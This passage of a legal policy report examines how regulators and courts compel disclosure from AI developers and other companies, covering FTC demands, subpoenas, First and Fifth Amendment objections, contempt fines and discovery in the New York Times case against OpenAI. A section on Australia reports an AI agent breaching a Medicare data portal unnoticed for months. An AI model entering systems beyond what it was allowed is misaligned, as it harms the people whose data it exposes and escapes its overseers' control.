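The FTC is also investigating METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026), published two weeks before the demands went out. An outside evaluator may hold test results and correspondence that the developer would rather not produce, so a demand to the evaluator gives investigators another way to get the evidence. Such demands could also lead developers to share less with evaluators.

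The FTC can also issue orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which require a company to file a written report even if the agency suspects no violation. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about chatbots that act as companions. A 6(b) order suits an industry-wide study, such as one of how developers test their agents. If a company still hasn't filed its report 30 days after a notice of default, the statutory penalty is only about $700 a day after adjustments for inflation, or roughly $255,000 a year. The government has to sue to collect it.

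Most federal agencies can't punish someone for ignoring a subpoena. A company that objects to an FTC demand can first ask the agency to narrow or cancel it. If the FTC refuses and the company still doesn't comply, the agency has to ask a federal district court to order compliance. The company risks contempt only if it keeps refusing after the judge issues that order.

The judge's review is narrow. The test comes from United States v. Morton Salt (1950), in which salt producers refused to file reports showing that they were obeying an earlier order. The Supreme Court held that a demand is enforceable if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency may investigate even "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Judges also consider the burden on the company, which generally has to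 show that compliance would seriously disrupt its business. An AI developer would therefore have little success arguing at this stage that it did nothing wrong. It could make a stronger argument that a sweeping demand, such as one for every log from a year of training, goes far beyond any consumer protection question.

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas on any subject on which Congress could legislate, which includes frontier AI. Democrats control both houses of the Congress that sits from January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A witness who refuses to comply commits contempt of Congress, a misdemeanour that carries a fine and up to a year in jail. But the full chamber has to vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department, which answers to President Trump, then decides whether to prosecute. Either chamber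 can instead ask a court to order compliance. House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so a company that resists one issued in early 2027 only has to hold out until January 2029.

The White House has tried to require disclosure without new legislation. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. But according to Curi, his Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 that all AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents and fix them. An announcement alone doesn't bind a private company, so a developer could ask which statute authorizes the mandate. Few would want to ask, because the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the group.

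### The constitutional objections

Developers can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies express views on contested political questions.

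Courts are more lenient when the government requires a seller to state plain facts about its product. Under Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), courts usually uphold such a requirement if the facts are uncontroversial and it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome. An AI disclosure requirement is therefore more likely to be upheld if a court sees the disclosure as a product label rather than an opinion.

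Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 29 December 2025 to strike down California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data covering 12 categories of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". Such a possibility can fall well short of a likelihood, so the two statements are compatible, but the ruling is a weaker victory for California than the headlines suggested.

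The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute supports transparency laws on free speech grounds, arguing that a few large companies control what the public can know about AI systems and that disclosure helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

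A ruling for xAI would threaten requirements to publish information more than powers to inspect it. A subpoena for existing logs doesn't make a company write anything new, and a confidential report to a regulator doesn't make it address the public. The safety frameworks required by the three state laws are more vulnerable to challenge because a developer has to explain how it judges catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. The states would answer that each developer chooses its own thresholds and only has to describe them truthfully.

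Another objection rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Trade secrets can count as property, as the Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984). Monsanto had submitted safety data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court found that using or disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, could be a taking. It found no taking of data submitted later, because Monsanto by then knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products. Even where there was a taking, the remedy was compensation, and the Court would not stop the disclosure.

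Legislators can draw on both halves of that decision. If a law states from the start who will see a developer's material and what they may do with it, the developer can't later claim that the government broke a promise. If the regulator keeps the material confidential, the secret retains most of its value. Developers could respond by citing Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), which held that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for property, and argue that the same is true of selling access to a chatbot. Publication carries more legal risk than confidential inspection, because in Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002) a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

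The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches matters most for surprise inspections. Los Angeles used to let police read hotel guest registers on demand, and an owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The Court left a narrow exception for closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. Frontier AI would probably not qualify today, because it has no federal licensing and only a few state laws cover it.

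Patel affects how an inspection law is written more than what it can cover. The hotel only needed an opportunity for review, and police could guard the register in the meantime to prevent tampering. An AI law could similarly require a developer to preserve a model and its logs once an inspector asks for them, and give a judge a few days to hear objections. The delay would do limited harm if the evidence stayed intact.

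### Proposals for inspection

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much stronger power in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to supply code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model on request. They could not release a system without complying, and would face penalties of at least $1 million a day for violations.

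A developer that did not comply for a year would owe at least $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The daily penalty would also avoid the weakness of the EU's one-off fines. Monsanto offers some support for the bill, since a developer would hand over its material in return for permission to release a product. But if the penalty started before a developer could go before a judge, Patel would give the company a strong defence. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January because pending bills lapse when a Congress ends. According to Barmann, a comprehensive AI bill has also not passed so far, although OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

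In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring frontier labs to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. His plan would also let the government block risky training. Permanent evaluators could find things that no subpoena would have covered. Unlike OpenAI's voluntary programme, a statute could prevent the company from setting the terms of access, provided it specified those terms in detail.

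David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself, which companies often do by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford. The objection has some force, because Amodei's company, Anthropic, would help define safe practice and could afford compliance more easily than a start-up could. The objection is stronger against the power to block training, which could stop a challenger from catching up, than against inspection, which would expose Anthropic's own internals. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would spare most small companies, but it would not protect a rival just above the threshold or settle who chooses the evaluators.

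### Britain and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, strong powers of this kind over a different industry, online services. Ofcom can require information from companies, interview their staff, appoint an outside expert to report on a company, and enter premises to inspect or audit. It can also require a company to let Ofcom officials watch a test of an algorithm remotely, in real time. The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and Ofcom can add a daily penalty. Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager, who may commit a crime by failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company answers its requests for information.

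The Act covers search engines, pornography sites and services that host users' content. Ofcom can therefore question a developer whose chatbot searches the web or lets users share what it produces, but not one that is testing an unreleased agent on its own servers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but it relies on agreements with developers and has no comparable powers to compel them.

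Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026, and that the government learned of it only in September. Until then, the authorities did not know there was anything to ask about. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Bonta's complaint seems to refer to the same breach when it mentions attacks on foreign government databases that store sensitive health information.

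Australia's privacy law requires the organisation that holds the data to report a serious breach. An agency that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it, and the law doesn't require the developer whose agent got in to do so. The American state laws would not have filled the gap either, because developers report to California's emergency office under SB 53 and to state agencies in Illinois. A law that covers future cases would have to require the developer to notify the owner of the system its agent entered, with a deadline that runs from the day the developer discovers the intrusion.

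## How does a court force a company that refuses, and when does it fail?

When a company keeps refusing, an American judge's main tool is civil contempt. Contempt, or the threat of it, has made Yahoo, Twitter and a small email provider hand over data within days. But it failed for years to get a breathalyser's source code from a manufacturer in another state.

### From order to fine

A judge usually has to give a company that misses a deadline a second chance to comply before fining it. In *In re Sealed Case* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a fine against Twitter, and Judge Pan's opinion sets out the steps. A judge first issues an order. If the company disobeys, the judge finds it in contempt and sets both a penalty and a new deadline for complying. The company owes the penalty only if it misses the new deadline too.

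Whoever wants the material has to prove the disobedience by clear and convincing evidence, a standard higher than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The company gets notice and a hearing but no jury. Beres notes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the judge at the hearing is the same one whose order the accused disobeyed. Courts accept these limited protections because they don't regard a penalty that the company can end at any time by obeying as punishment.

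A judge can jail a person in civil contempt for as long as that person is able to comply but refuses. A company can't be jailed, but the judge can also address the order to its executives.

A company that cannot comply has a good defence, because no fine can make it do the impossible. According to the legal reference page *contempt of court*, the company must explain the obstacle "categorically and in detail". In *Falstaff Brewing Corporation v. Miller Brewing Company*, Falstaff argued that it could not return documents that had gone missing. The appeals court reversed the contempt order but left Falstaff to pay for the "vain quest for the lost files". An AI developer could use this defence if it had deleted an agent's logs before anyone asked for them. The defence would be weaker for a retired model whose weights are still in storage, because running the model again may be expensive but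 is possible.

The company can also argue that the order was ambiguous. An order to give experts "meaningful access" to a model leaves room for honest disagreement about what the developer has to do. It is much harder to misunderstand an order to let two named experts send 10,000 queries a day to a particular version from 1 June. But a company that finds an order unclear has to say so in time. Pan cites an earlier case in which a company lost partly because it had neither asked for clarification nor requested an extension before its deadline.

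A company that has delivered most of the material may claim substantial compliance. Pan's court has never decided whether this defence exists. If it does, the company must show that it took "all reasonable steps" within its power, and good faith alone isn't enough. Larkfield, the fictional developer that gave a hospital logs without timestamps, would struggle to meet this test if its engineers could have exported the timestamps in an afternoon.

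How soon a company can appeal a civil contempt order depends on whether it is a party to the case. A company that isn't a party, such as one subpoenaed in someone else's lawsuit, can appeal at once. A party generally has to wait until the case ends, as the Tenth Circuit (1998) noted when lawyers for a college sports association appealed a discovery penalty. Defying an order so as to get an early appeal therefore works best for non-parties, and works for parties mainly when the contempt is criminal.

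An appeal doesn't automatically stop the fine. Twitter asked two courts to suspend payment and both refused, so it paid the money into an account held by the court. The court could have refunded it if Twitter had won.

### Criminal contempt and the limit in Bagwell

Criminal contempt punishes a company for something it has already done. The company can't escape the penalty by complying later, so the court must provide the protections of a criminal trial, including proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, for serious penalties, a jury.

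A judge who waits too long to penalise a company may be left with only criminal contempt. Environmental Law Reporter's *In re E.I. DuPont de Nemours & Co.-Benlate Litigation* describes a case in which a trial judge waited until the lawsuit had ended to penalise DuPont for disobeying a discovery order. By then DuPont could no longer comply, so the penalty could not have coerced it, and the appeals court treated the penalty as criminal. The same would apply to an AI developer that had destroyed the logs it was supposed to produce.

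The US Supreme Court distinguished civil from criminal contempt in a case about a coal strike. In 1989 a Virginia judge ordered the mineworkers' union not to block mine entrances, throw objects or damage vehicles, and to put supervisors at its picket sites. After finding 72 violations, he announced that each future violation would cost $100,000 if violent and $20,000 if not. He then found more than 400 violations and imposed over $64 million in fines, without a jury. He called the fines civil because the union could avoid them by obeying.

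Writing for the Supreme Court in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), Justice Blackmun rejected the argument that announcing a fine in advance makes it civil, since any citizen can avoid a criminal fine by obeying the law. Once the union had violated the order, it owed a fixed sum that it could do nothing to reduce. The Court also gave weight to the size of the fines, the months of misconduct outside the courtroom, and the judge's policing of "an entire code of conduct" that he had written himself. Under those conditions, the union was entitled to a criminal jury trial.

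Blackmun wrote that a daily fine for failing to carry out an order closely resembles jailing someone until he complies, which is the classic form of civil contempt. Daily fines for disobeying most disclosure orders fit this description. If a judge orders a developer to hand over last June's test results, the developer can end the fine by doing so.

The limit in *Bagwell* is more likely to apply to an order for continuing access. Suppose a judge requires a developer to let evaluators attend safety meetings, read internal messages and test every new model for two years, and sets a fine of $1 million for each breach. The developer would argue that it is entitled to a jury because the order amounts to a code of conduct with preset fines. The judge could avoid much of this problem by enforcing one duty at a time. If the evaluators lose access to the messages, a daily fine could run until the developer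 restores it.

### Yahoo, Lavabit and Twitter

The US government had directed Yahoo to help it monitor people outside the country, and Yahoo objected that the Fourth Amendment required individual warrants. On 25 April 2008 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works mostly in secret, ordered the company to comply. Yahoo asked the court to suspend the order while it appealed.

The U.S. Department of Justice responded with its *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* (2008), which asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court refused to suspend the order and Yahoo didn't begin complying within 24 hours. On 9 May the judge refused to suspend the order, according to the docket entry for Walton (2008) in *In re Directives to Yahoo! Inc*. Yahoo (2008) later told the court that its lawyers had received the ruling on 12 May and that it had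 started complying the same day. By 14 May it was monitoring every account on the government's list that it could find in its system. Yahoo lost its appeal in August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*.

Yahoo avoided the fine, which would have been $1.75 million for the first week, or about 0.02% of its $7.2 billion revenue that year. But the total would have matched the whole year's revenue by the end of the twelfth week, according to a Washington Post story in the NZ Herald. Securities law would also have required Yahoo to tell shareholders about such a fine, even though the case was classified, according to the same story. Yahoo may have given in simply because the court had refused its last request for delay.

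Lavabit, an encrypted email service run by Ladar Levison, resisted for longer. On 28 June 2013 a court ordered it to let the FBI collect data about one customer's messages, such as the sender and recipient, but not their contents. Levison told agents he would not defeat his own system. According to Judge Agee's opinion in *In re Under Seal* (2014), he then spent eleven days ignoring repeated requests to talk.

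In July Levison offered to collect the data himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the 60-day surveillance period, or earlier when his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it needed the data immediately and could not have checked whether his data was accurate. An AI developer makes a similar offer when it proposes to run an auditor's tests itself and report the results, though it may have better reasons than Levison did.

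Levison eventually let the FBI install its device, but it was useless without the encryption keys. His objection that the keys would expose all his customers had merit, because Lavabit had more than 400,000 users and only five pairs of keys. The judge nevertheless thought it reasonable to trust the government to collect only the data it was entitled to, and on 1 August he ordered Levison to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. the next day.

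Just before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. The government told him to supply them in a standard electronic format by the morning of 5 August. When he didn't, the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day. Levison handed over the keys two days later and closed the company.

The fine worked in two days, but the government had already permanently lost six weeks of data. It could have asked for a penalty in early July, when Levison was not answering its calls. It could also have asked the judge to specify the file format in the order, which would have made the printout an obvious breach.

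Lavabit's appeal failed largely because Levison had not made his legal arguments to the trial judge. He had offered only one sentence about his network's security, and on appeal Judge Agee refused to treat this "vague statement of personal preference" as a challenge to the court's authority. The ruling therefore gives limited support to anyone who wants to demand a company's most sensitive secrets. A developer with good lawyers would raise all its objections at the start, and a judge would have to answer them.

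Twitter's case moved faster. On 17 January 2023 a court issued a warrant for data from Donald Trump's account, with a deadline of 27 January, and ordered Twitter not to tell him about the warrant. The government needed two days to deliver the papers because Twitter's web page for legal requests wasn't working. On 1 February the company said it would produce nothing until a court had decided whether the secrecy order violated its freedom of speech.

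The judge put the speech argument on a separate, slower schedule and held a hearing about the missing data on 7 February. She asked Twitter's lawyer whether the company could produce everything by 5 p.m., and the lawyer believed it could. The judge then adopted the government's proposed fine, which would start at $50,000 a day and double every day.

Twitter delivered only part of the data on time. Over the next two days it raised new questions about dates and types of posts. It finished at 8:06 p.m. on 9 February, 51 hours late, which the judge counted as three days because the fine increased at midnight. Twitter owed $50,000 for the first day, $100,000 for the second and $200,000 for the third, a total of $350,000.

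Twitter argued that it could not have worked faster after the hearing. If so, the fine may have achieved little, and the judge's firm deadline and item-by-item review of the warrant were what mattered. The appeals court was unsympathetic because Twitter had received the warrant on 19 January and could have asked its questions then.

Judges could also require an AI developer to produce evidence before they rule on its objections. For example, the developer could have to hand over logs while it argues about whether the public may see them. This is less fair when the developer objects to anyone outside the company seeing the material, because outside experts will already have read it if the developer later wins. In that case, the judge can require the developer to preserve the material or deposit it with the court under seal until the objection is resolved.

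All three companies had people and property within the court's reach, and they were refusing to provide something that clearly existed and that they could deliver. The government was also pursuing urgent investigations, and judges tend to hear such cases quickly. A hospital suing a developer would probably wait longer.

### How large a fine would a frontier developer notice?

A flat fine of $50,000 a day would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue roughly $18 million for a full year of refusal, or 0.04% of its revenue. Such a company might well pay that to keep damaging test results or a valuable training method secret.

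A fine that starts at $50,000 and doubles every day reaches $102.4 million on day 12 and $204.8 million on day 13, when it passes the developer's daily revenue. By day 20 the accumulated fines exceed $52 billion, more than the developer earns in a year. The schedules below all apply to this developer.

| Fine | When it passes a day's revenue | Total after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 a day, flat | Never | $1.5 million |
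| $250,000 a day, doubling weekly, as the government sought against Yahoo | Day 71 | About $34 million |
| $50,000 a day, doubling daily, as in Twitter's case | Day 13 | About $54 trillion |
| The same, with a ceiling of one day's revenue | Reaches it on day 13 | About $2.7 billion |
| The same, with a ceiling of 5% of a day's revenue | Never | About $163 million |

A doubling fine is useful because the judge doesn't have to know in advance how large a fine will make the company comply. The fine is small for the first few days, which gives a company that has made an honest mistake time to correct it. But without a cap, the fine soon becomes absurdly large. Twitter pointed out that after about a month it would have owed more than the world's annual output.

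Judge Pan agreed that a doubling schedule "generally would be improper without an upper limit on the daily fine". Her court upheld the fine against Twitter only because Twitter had never objected to the formula, had promised to comply that day, and ended up owing a modest sum for a company that had sold for more than $40 billion. A frontier developer's lawyers would object immediately, so a judge who wants the fine upheld on appeal should set a ceiling from the start.

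The judge would also need to explain the amount. In an earlier mineworkers' case, United States v. United Mine Workers (1947), the Supreme Court told judges to consider the harm that continued disobedience would cause, how likely the proposed penalty is to work, and the defendant's financial resources. The judge would have to find that the developer is disobeying a clear order and can comply by the deadline. The judge would then need evidence that a smaller fine has failed or would not make the developer comply, and that the delay is causing harm, perhaps because the model is still in use.

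Choosing a measure of the developer's resources may be difficult. Pan mentions a fine of $25,000 a day against a company with $190 million in annual profits, which is about 5% of a day's profit. A fast-growing AI developer may have enormous revenue and no profit, and its lawyers would say that revenue overstates what it can afford. The judge in Twitter's case looked at the company's sale price and its owner's fortune of more than $180 billion. Cash in the bank would be another reasonable measure, since it shows what the company could pay without closing.

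Courts have fined other large companies much less than these calculations suggest. Pan cites flat fines of $50,000 a day against a state-owned corporation and against banks worth billions of dollars. A ceiling of $137 million would far exceed those fines. Cordray has argued that the constitutional ban on excessive fines should apply to contempt penalties, and a developer facing such a sum would surely make the same argument. A ceiling of 5% of daily revenue would be easier to defend. It would still allow fines of nearly $7 million a day against this developer, and the EU's competition regulation already uses the same percentage for its daily penalties.

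### Why Florida could not get the breathalyser code

CMI, a Kentucky company, makes the Intoxilyzer, which police use to measure alcohol in drivers' breath. Drivers accused of drunk driving wanted their experts to read the device's source code and check whether it calculated the results correctly. CMI insisted that the code was a trade secret.

In November 2005 a court in Sarasota County, Florida, ordered the state to produce the Intoxilyzer's source code. According to Gelman, in *Florida Court Rules That State Must Produce Intoxilyzer Source Code*, only the defence's expert could examine the code, and he had to return it without making copies. By 2007 defendants had also subpoenaed the manufacturer, CMI, which didn't respond in Florida. It went instead to a court in its home county in Kentucky, where a judge quashed the subpoena.

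The Florida judge, Kimberly Bonner, replied that the Kentucky order had no force in her court. In August 2007 she held CMI in contempt and gave it 20 days to hand over the code or pay $3,200 a day, according to a news report reprinted in Law Offices of Taylor and Taylor's *Judge: Divulge Breathalyzer Code…or Else*. She charged $100 for each case that could not go ahead, so the fine reflected the backlog in her court rather than what it would take to make CMI comply.

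By September 2008 the fines had passed $1.2 million, according to a reader's summary in Slashdot's *Judge Rules Defense Can Get DUI Machine Source Code*. That is plausible, since $3,200 a day adds up to $1.2 million after 375 days. The summary says CMI "racked up" the fines and doesn't mention any payment. CMI had no offices or employees in Florida, so collecting the money would probably have meant going to a court in Kentucky, where CMI could have argued that Bonner had no power over it.

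CMI did have a registered agent in Florida, a representative appointed to receive legal papers. Another defendant, Janet Landrum, delivered her subpoena to the agent. A Florida appeals court accepted this delivery in *CMI, Inc. v. Landrum* (2010), in an opinion by Judge Morris, because CMI was doing business in the state and Landrum wanted only documents, not testimony. The decision didn't produce the code quickly, and in May 2011 prosecutors reportedly dropped Landrum's case to avoid a ruling that might have endangered other breath-test prosecutions.

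Florida's Supreme Court rejected the Landrum approach two years later in *Ulloa v. CMI, Inc.* (2013). The court explained that receiving legal papers in Florida doesn't give a Florida judge power over documents in Kentucky. A company that does business in a state can often be sued there, but CMI was only a witness in someone else's criminal case, and a Florida subpoena for a witness has no force outside the state.

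The defendants should have used a procedure that all fifty states have adopted for criminal cases. A Florida judge certifies that the evidence is material and sends the certificate to a judge in the witness's home state. That judge holds a hearing, decides whether the evidence is needed and whether producing it would cause undue hardship, and can punish the witness for refusing. CMI didn't dispute that defendants could subpoena its evidence this way.

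The rule protects a company from having to answer every court in the country on that court's terms. It also lets a judge in the company's home state make the final decision, and a Kentucky judge had already sided with CMI in the Sarasota dispute. Pariente left open whether the result would differ if the company itself were under criminal investigation. The decision concerns criminal cases, so it doesn't prevent a state from suing a developer that has harmed people there and demanding evidence from it as a party.

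### How Minnesota and New Jersey obtained access

In 2008 Minnesota sued CMI in federal court over rights to the code, relying on a January 1997 agreement with the company. Because CMI was a defendant, the state did not face the question on which the drivers in Florida lost.

The state was an unlikely advocate for disclosure because it was also prosecuting the drivers who wanted the code. A year earlier, it had told the Minnesota courts that it had no right to the code and that suing CMI for it would be frivolous. The federal judge, Donovan Frank, therefore let a group of drivers join the case. The drivers' filing, *Plaintiffs-Intervenors' Objection and Memorandum in Opposition to Proposed Consent Judgment* (Bergstrom, Zenobian and colleagues, 2009), gives their account of what happened next.

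The state and CMI negotiated a settlement without the drivers, and in early 2009 Frank refused to approve it. He thought it unreasonable to make defendants travel to Kentucky, since some were poor enough to need a public defender. He also doubted that a bound paper copy and a redacted electronic version would allow a proper analysis. He suggested that CMI make the code available at a state agency in Minnesota, under a protective order. CMI said it was disappointed, according to MPR News' *Judge in Minn. denies Intoxilyzer settlement*.

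Pressure on the state increased in April, when Minnesota's Supreme Court held that a driver could obtain the code by showing how it might help his defence. In June the state and CMI announced a second settlement. MPR News' *Breathalyzer maker agrees to give state access to code* (2009) reports that defendants could read the full electronic code at CMI's headquarters in Kentucky or a printed, hardbound copy in Minnesota.

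The drivers objected again, comparing the printed copy to a photograph of a gun given to an expert who needs to test the gun itself. The electronic version was available only from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., but some automated tests must run for more than eight hours without interruption. It also left out earlier versions of the code, which might have revealed errors introduced by updates. An association of about 50 defence lawyers called the paper copy "practically useless", according to MPR News' *Defense attorneys want broader access to breathalyzer code*.

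These were serious objections, but the state did disclose the code. Drivers across the state then brought challenges, which the Minnesota Supreme Court describes in *In re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings*. *Breath Tests* (Denning, 2013) reports that the state mostly won. Minnesota's drivers got flawed access within about two years of the lawsuit, while Florida's were still arguing in 2013 about where to send a subpoena.

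The second settlement also shows the risk of leaving a government customer to negotiate access. Under it, CMI would pay the state $50,000 for experts to "analyze and defend" the code. A government that relies on an AI model could have similar reasons to accept weak terms. Frank reduced that risk by giving a say to the people who needed to examine the code.

New Jersey used a machine from a different manufacturer, Dräger, which joined the litigation there. According to Bergstrom and colleagues, experts in State v. Chun (2008) examined the code in their own laboratories, where they could use their usual tools and run tests overnight. CMI's terms would have prevented this. Dräger could still argue for restrictions, but as a participant in the case rather than by staying out of the court's reach.

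### Excluding the results

A court that has no power over a manufacturer can still refuse to rely on its machine. If CMI won't let anyone check the code in its breath-test machine, a judge can exclude the result and leave the prosecution to prove its case with a blood test or the officer's observations.

Losing the test results immediately harms the prosecution and the public, because some drunk drivers may go free. But it also gives the manufacturer's customers a reason to demand the code or buy another machine. Minnesota police used the Intoxilyzer in about 24,000 of the state's 38,699 impaired driving incidents in 2007, so the loss would have been a serious problem for prosecutors. According to Bergstrom and colleagues, at least two counties had already stopped using the machine by June 2009, and the state's forensic laboratory was preparing for more blood and urine tests.

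This approach could work against an AI developer when someone wants to use its system as evidence. A judge might exclude a facial recognition match if the developer won't let the defence examine the software. In the hospital's lawsuit, the judge could stop Larkfield from using its safety tests to show the agent was safe unless the hospital's expert can check them. But this wouldn't put pressure on a developer with bad test results, which would want them excluded anyway.

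### A developer in another country

Florida would have more difficulty if the company were abroad. Suppose Larkfield is based in California and its AI agent damages a hospital in Toronto. A Canadian court orders Larkfield to hand over its test results, but the company has no office, staff or bank account in Canada. The judge can impose a fine that doubles every day, but Larkfield can ignore it as long as it keeps its money and people out of Canada, because American courts generally won't collect another country's fines.

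The Canadian hospital could ask a court in California for help. Under a federal law, section 1782 of title 28, US judges may order a company in their district to provide evidence for a case in another country. The Supreme Court held in Intel v. AMD (2004) that this can include evidence for a European Commission investigation, but also that judges are free to refuse. They consider whether the foreign court wants the help and how burdensome the order would be. If the judge in California issued the order and Larkfield disobeyed it, the company would face contempt in a court that could enforce penalties against everything it owns. This resembles the procedure that Pariente required in Ulloa, except that the hospital would rely on the judge's discretion rather than a reciprocal agreement between states.

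An American court would have a harder time getting evidence from a Chinese developer. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval. The US Supreme Court held in the Aérospatiale case (1987) that a foreign law of this kind doesn't stop an American judge from ordering a party to produce evidence. But the developer could be punished in China for obeying the order or fined in the United States for refusing. If it had no American assets to lose, it would have good reason to refuse.

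Most developers with many foreign customers are at least partly within reach of courts in those customers' countries. A court may be able to seize money that local businesses owe the developer, or subpoena a local cloud company that hosts the model. The cloud company could have logs of how customers used the model, but probably not the developer's internal test results.

A legislature can also require a foreign developer to keep a representative and documents within its jurisdiction. Article 54 of the EU's AI Act makes most developers from outside the EU appoint a representative there before they sell a general-purpose model in the EU. Unlike CMI's agent in Florida, the representative has to keep a copy of the model's technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. The Act also imposes duties on the developer directly, so the developer can't claim to be only a witness in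 someone else's case. However, the representative doesn't hold the model's weights or logs, and the Commission would still need the developer's cooperation to get them.

A government that buys access to a model has the same opportunity as Minnesota and can use it before any dispute begins. The contract could name the court that will hear disputes, have the developer accept its authority, and state where and in what format experts may examine the system. It could also let the government withhold payment until the developer complies, which would work even if the developer had no other assets in the country.

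## What have courts obtained from AI developers, and how was it delayed?

Courts have made AI developers hand over training data, source code, internal messages and more than 100 million chatbot conversations. As far as the public record shows, no plaintiff has obtained the secret weights of a frontier model or a developer's internal safety tests.

The best-documented dispute is a copyright case against OpenAI. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other publishers followed. They accuse OpenAI of copying millions of articles to train its models. OpenAI argues that training is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang supervises the exchange of evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her orders.

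### Searching the training data in a locked room

The publishers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used and how often ChatGPT repeated them. The Times sent its first requests on 23 February 2024. The publishers describe the next five months as an exchange of calls and emails about the terms (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

In September 2024 OpenAI told Wang that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. It offered to let the publishers' experts search the data on laptops it supplied, in a single room in San Francisco. Wang questioned why this would be more efficient than OpenAI searching its own data, but she approved the arrangement. The court also let the publishers examine ChatGPT's source code, though only in an offline review room, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

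The publishers counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They complained that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches that were still running. In November, OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. The publishers said at the time that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* gives a different account, in which the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI adds that no data was lost and that the Times only had to run its searches again. But even if OpenAI is right, the publishers lost work because they kept it on a machine their opponent controlled. An auditor working on a developer's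 servers would run the same risk unless the terms of access allowed backups elsewhere.

The publishers then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. They say OpenAI produced results from searches of its training data nine months after telling Wang that it couldn't search the data efficiently.

### The order to keep chat logs

ChatGPT's logs were more urgent because OpenAI routinely deleted some of them. In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep any conversations that contained their content. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to identify those conversations, which made a narrow order difficult. On 13 May Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete.

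The order covered people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, including users who had chosen to delete their chats. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the publishers' request inappropriate and promised to fight any demand that compromised users' privacy. OpenAI also argued that it had already kept tens of billions of conversations, and that the publishers had never tried to show these were unrepresentative. It denied deleting any user data in response to the litigation.

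Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it permissible to infer that some users would delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. In October Wang ended OpenAI's duty to keep most new conversations.

### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI says the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. By July 2025 they were asking for 120 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that the cost of preparing the data rose with every extra record and offered 20 million conversations with personal details removed. The publishers accepted this as a first step.

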